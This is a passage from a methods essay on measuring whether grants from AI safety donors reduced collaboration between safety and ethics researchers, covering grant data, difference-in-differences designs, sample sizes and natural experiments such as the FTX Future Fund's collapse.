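Donors' own grant lists are the best starting point because they usually give dates and amounts. However, they often name an organisation instead of the people it pays. For example, Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview. Some lists leave out individuals. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on career transition plans for people who had held the fund's grants, but its page gives only the total.

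Acknowledgement sections, where authors thank their funders, can fill some of the gaps. Bibliographic databases collect this information, and two recent studies measured how much they miss. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, looked up 5,004 papers they knew the Dutch Research Council had funded. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, checked database records against the acknowledgements in samples of 100 to 250 papers.

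| Database | Dutch-funded papers with any funding data | Average share of a paper's funders found | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 67% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAlex | 78% | 68% | 42% |
| Scopus | 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Dimensions | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Web of Science | 83% | 78% | 54% |

Coverage of AI safety donors is probably worse. The Dutch council is a large public funder, but it was named correctly in the Crossref records of only 53% of the papers. Dalsgaard and colleagues matched almost every funder name that appeared on at least 1,000 papers to a known organisation, but failed to match 73.5% of the names that appeared on ten or fewer. A small existential-risk charity is more likely to be among these rare names. OpenAlex has also started reading acknowledgements directly, but Kramer and de Jonge found that it had done this for only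 7% of papers whose free copy was in a repository, compared with 78% of those that were free on the publisher's site. Many safety papers are on arXiv, which is a repository.

Coverage also changes over time. The share of new papers with funding data in Web of Science rose from 5% in 2005 to more than half in 2021. An analyst who dated each researcher's first grant by the first acknowledgement in the database could mistake better record-keeping for new funding. Award dates from funders are safer, and they are becoming easier to obtain. OpenAlex had imported 11.5 million grants from funders' records when it described the project.

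Salaries and fellowships are the hardest funding to trace. Someone whose institute runs on donations may not thank the donor, and an acknowledgement on a paper with 20 authors seldom shows whose work the grant paid for. The analyst therefore has to search CVs, archived staff pages and lists of fellows. *Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) used CVs, LinkedIn and personal web pages to follow 1,132 applicants for a Swiss grant, so a search like this is feasible for about a thousand people. If the search finds nothing for someone, the analyst should record their funding as "unknown", because recording them as "unfunded" would put some grant recipients in the comparison group.

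The next step is to match the names to publication records. Davies, Gush and colleagues (2020), in *Research Funding and Collaboration*, did this for New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which supports basic research. They matched applicants by email address, ORCID number and similar names, and accepted an inexact name match only if the applicant's collaborators matched as well. They started with 16,400 applicants and ended with 13,193 usable researchers. Matching on collaborators can favour people who collaborate a lot, so they repeated the analysis without those matches and got the same results.

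### An outcome that labels cannot create

Homophily is a poor outcome measure because of the circular labelling described earlier. A better measure is the share of a researcher's new co-authors who appear on an earlier list of the other field's authors.

The analyst might use papers from 2018 to 2020 to list ethics authors and safety authors, then freeze both lists so that later papers cannot change anyone's label. Suppose Edie, the invented safety researcher from the five-author example, writes with eight people for the first time between 2023 and 2025. Four are on the safety list, one is on the ethics list, and three are students with no earlier papers. Edie's cross-field share is 20%, or one of the five listed co-authors. The analyst should also report the number of students left out, since a fast-growing field will have many.

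The analyst should also report the number of cross-field co-authors, because their share of one researcher's co-authors, like their share across a whole field, can fall even when their number does not. *The Impact of Funding on Research Collaboration* (2010) found that grants increased Argentine scientists' number of co-authors. If a grant raises a safety researcher's number of new co-authors from 10 to 16, and two are ethics researchers both before and after the grant, the cross-field share falls from 20% to 12.5%.

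Some researchers will have no new labeled co-authors in one of the periods, so their share can't be calculated for that period. If grants let people post on forums instead of submitting to conferences, the funded researchers who drop out of the data may be the ones who lost the most contact with the other field. Reporting how many people drop out of each group would show whether this is a risk.

### Comparing changes in two groups

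Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

| Cross-field share of new co-authors | Before the grants | After the grants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded safety researchers | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Matched unfunded safety researchers | 18% | 14% | −4 points |
| Estimated effect of funding | | | −4 points |

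Funded researchers' share fell from 20% to 12%. The share also fell by 4 points among researchers without grants, perhaps because safety grew so quickly that everyone had more safety colleagues to choose from. If funded researchers had followed the same trend, their share would have fallen to 16%, so the estimated effect of the grants is −4 points. Looking only at funded researchers would give −8 points because it ignores that trend, and comparing the two groups only after the grants would give −2 points because it ignores the funded group's higher starting point.

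This calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received a grant, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can test this directly, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. If the shares one period earlier were 21% and 19%, both groups fell by one point before the grants, which supports the assumption. If they were 24% and 18%, the funded group had already fallen by 4 points relative to the other, and the apparent effect could be a continuation of that trend.

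A placebo test is a more formal version of this check. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of US education research, ran one by treating each grant as if it had arrived three years early and using only data from before the real award. The test found no significant effect on publications or citations. An effect at the false date would have meant that the funded researchers were already on a different path.

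Choosing a similar comparison group makes parallel trends more likely. For safety researchers, the analyst could match on career stage, number of papers, topic, type of employer and earlier cross-field share. But matching on earlier values of the outcome makes a test for parallel earlier trends less informative. In a study of Swedish grants, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) matched scientists on how similar their work was to a call for proposals in each of the previous five years. They found that the groups' earlier trends were parallel, but the matching had made that result very likely. The analyst could avoid this problem by leaving one earlier period out of the matching and using it only for the test.

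Errors in the grant records usually make the estimate too small. Suppose 200 funded researchers change by an average of −8 points and 200 unfunded researchers by −4, but the records miss 60 of the funded ones. Those 60 end up in the comparison group, whose average change becomes −4.9 points. The estimated effect shrinks from −4 points to about −3.1.

The indirect effects described earlier also shrink the estimated difference, because the money changes both groups and subtracting one from the other removes part of its effect. One solution is to compare whole institutions. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) did this in *Science under Threat?* to study political pressure on US science in 2025. They compared economists at universities that depended heavily on federal money with economists at other US universities and in Britain, whether or not the individual economists held grants. For AI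 safety, an analyst could compare all safety researchers at universities where donors paid for a centre with those at similar universities without one.

### How many researchers the study needs

For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of researchers in each is:

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

Each group needs 2 × (2.8 × s / d)² people, where d is the effect the study should be able to detect and s is the standard deviation of individual researchers' changes. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Individual changes vary widely because most people have only a few new co-authors in any period. If s is 30 points, detecting an effect of 4 points takes 2 × (2.8 × 30 / 4)² = 882 people in each group.

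That would be hard to achieve. The whole author network that Roytburg and Miller built has only 4,564 people, and far fewer would have new co-authors both before and after a particular date. A much larger comparison group helps, but even with an unlimited number of unfunded researchers, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 8 points with 100 funded researchers and about 19 points with 20.

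A small sample also weakens the parallel-trends check, because a study that cannot detect a difference of less than 19 points after the grants cannot rule out a difference of that size before them.

### Candidate natural experiments

Donors may have chosen researchers who were already separate, so an analyst would ideally use a natural experiment, in which some researchers gain or lose funding for reasons unrelated to their collaborations.

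Open Philanthropy's early grants for work on AI risk are the obvious candidate for studying a large donor's entry, but they came too early. The donor already existed by about 2018, the year FAccT and AIES began. Few authors were recognizable as ethics or safety researchers before then, so the analyst would have no earlier author lists or trend for comparison. The new conferences would also have changed who met whom at the same time as the grants did, and safety papers were still rare at the large conferences. Using the date of each person's first grant in later years would give a larger sample, but the donor would still have chosen the recipients.

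The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 cut off funding for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. The fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022. When its staff resigned, they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, Fortune reported.

ChatGPT appeared the same month FTX collapsed, and the quarrel over the pause letter followed in March 2023. Both could have changed whom safety researchers worked with. Comparing FTX grantees with other researchers would confuse the effects of these events with the effect of losing funding, especially if the grantees were more likely to study language models. A better comparison is between grantees who had already received their money and those still waiting for it, because both groups had won the fund's approval and both lived through ChatGPT's release.

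*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) uses a similar idea. It covers only US medical research grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually renewed, and compares laboratories whose renewal was more than 30 days late with laboratories whose funding was uninterrupted. Over 20% of renewals between 2005 and 2018 were late, so the sample was large.

FTX offers nothing comparable. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, announcements showed at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000, and only some of them would have been waiting for payment. Even if all 20 had lost everything, the study could not detect an effect smaller than about 19 points, which is nearly the whole starting share in the invented example. Including recipients of smaller grants would enlarge the sample, but a small grant probably has a small effect. Open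 Philanthropy also replaced some of the lost money, and because the fund made its grants in 2022, recipients had only months to form new working relationships before it collapsed. Interviews with the affected researchers would probably reveal more than a regression.

If a donor scores its applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off, a regression discontinuity design can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be much alike. The release of ChatGPT does not confound this comparison, because funded and unfunded applicants from the same round experienced it at the same point in their careers. The design also does not need to assume parallel trends.

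This design needs the scores of rejected applicants, which a donor would have to share in confidence. The Swiss National Science Foundation gave Baruffaldi and colleagues such records for nine years of applications. The sample for AI safety would be small, since only applicants near the cut-off are informative, although pooling several rounds and donors would help. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may respond differently to funding than the highest-scoring ones. The analyst should also keep every rejected applicant in the sample, including those who never reapplied. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) reports that rejected applicants who applied again later had higher citation impact than those who succeeded the first time, but that this probably reflected which of them chose to reapply.

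The US funding cuts of 2025 were a larger shock than the others and affected the ethics side. US agencies began screening grants for words such as "equity" and "diversity", and by January 2026 they had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 National Science Foundation grants. An analyst could check how many of those grants concerned AI, then compare ethics researchers who lost grants with those who kept them.

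Rohner and colleagues found that economists at the more exposed universities became 2.5 percentage points less likely than other US economists to use a flagged word when writing about gender, race or the environment. If ethics researchers did the same, keyword labels would make some of them seem to leave the field when they had only changed their wording. Frozen author lists would avoid this problem. The decline also extended to papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so researchers who kept their grants may have changed their behaviour too. This natural experiment would also only show what happens when ethics research loses public money, not how private donors affected safety research.

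### What grants have changed in other sciences

Studies of other sciences give some idea of the size of effect to expect. They suggest that established scientists are reluctant to change subject for money, but that grants can considerably affect whom they work with.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH set aside money for particular topics. Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took about four times as much grant money. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move, since for a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, all of Myers's examples of a next project, from closer than average to further than average, are still about viruses.

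The terms of a grant may matter as much as the amount. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists long-term freedom, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had short review cycles and fixed deliverables. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the institute's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more novel lines of work. They measured novelty partly by keywords, and acknowledged to MIT News that such measures are imperfect.

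Newer studies find that calls for research on particular topics have modest or temporary effects. Mancuso and Broström examined 21 Swedish calls with 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. Over the next five years, applicants' work moved towards the topic of the call by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than that of similar scientists who did not apply. But the losers moved almost as far (11.6%), and the winners did not move significantly further. Writing the application may have changed people's interests, or they may have applied because their interests were already changing. Mancuso and Broström say in the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), that they have not definitively separated these explanations.

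Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, found that among 10,475 British grant recipients, those whose funder had set the topic changed focus more than comparable researchers who had proposed their own. But both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland caused larger shifts than open ones. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less. An analyst who looked only at papers acknowledging AI safety donors could therefore overestimate the donors' influence.

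The effects on collaboration are larger. Baruffaldi and colleagues studied Swiss grants that paid for up to three years at a foreign institution. Among applicants near the cut-off, the share of co-authors who were new over the following five years was 20 percentage points higher for winners than for losers. The gap was 35 points among people who had not had such a grant before. Yet winners entered about as many new fields as losers (1.5 on average, against 1.6), and their new co-authors mostly worked in the winners' own area. The effect seems to come more from moving abroad than from the money, since losers who stayed in Switzerland generally found other funding.

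Davies and colleagues found that two New Zealand researchers were 13.8 percentage points more likely to publish together in a given year if they had applied for a grant together in the previous ten years. Winning the grant made no significant difference when the analysis allowed only a short time between proposal and publication. When that time approached the three years of a typical award, winning mattered rather than applying. A study of AI safety grants that stopped after a year or two could therefore miss the effect of funding.

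If these findings carry over to AI safety, a grant to a professor who stays in the same department would have little effect on contact with ethics researchers. A grant that pays someone to move to an institute where everyone works on safety could have a large effect. The study should therefore analyse the two kinds of grant separately.

None of this research covers people who are just starting out, though AI safety donors spend heavily on them through fellowships and student groups. Newcomers have no established subject to give up, so Myers's switching costs hardly apply. They also have no earlier collaborations, which rules out difference-in-differences. The best available test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place on a fellowship such as MATS with those who narrowly missed one. The outcome would be the share of their co-authors over the next three to five years who were on the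 earlier ethics list.

### What the possible results would mean

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Funded researchers' cross-field share and number of cross-field co-authors both fall, relative to the comparison group, with no earlier divergence | Grants reduced recipients' contact with ethics | Whether grants explain most of the separation |
| The share falls but the number does not | Grants gave recipients more colleagues in their own field | Whether those colleagues would otherwise have worked with ethics researchers |
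| The groups were already moving apart before the grants | Donors chose people who were losing contact anyway | Whether other donors' earlier grants had started the process |
| No difference, with a narrow margin of error | Grants had little direct effect on established researchers | Whether donors influenced newcomers or made topics popular |
| No difference, with a wide margin of error | Very little | Whether a larger study would find an effect |
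| The cross-field share rises | Grants helped recipients work across the fields | Whether the same donors increased the separation in other ways |

Even a clear negative effect could be too small to explain the separation. If about a quarter of safety researchers had donors' money, in line with the LessWrong survey, and the funding lowered their cross-field share by 4 points, the average for all safety researchers would fall by about one point, compared with the gap of about 30 points calculated earlier. The two measures differ because one counts only new co-authors, but a direct effect would have to be many times larger than 4 points to account for most of that gap.
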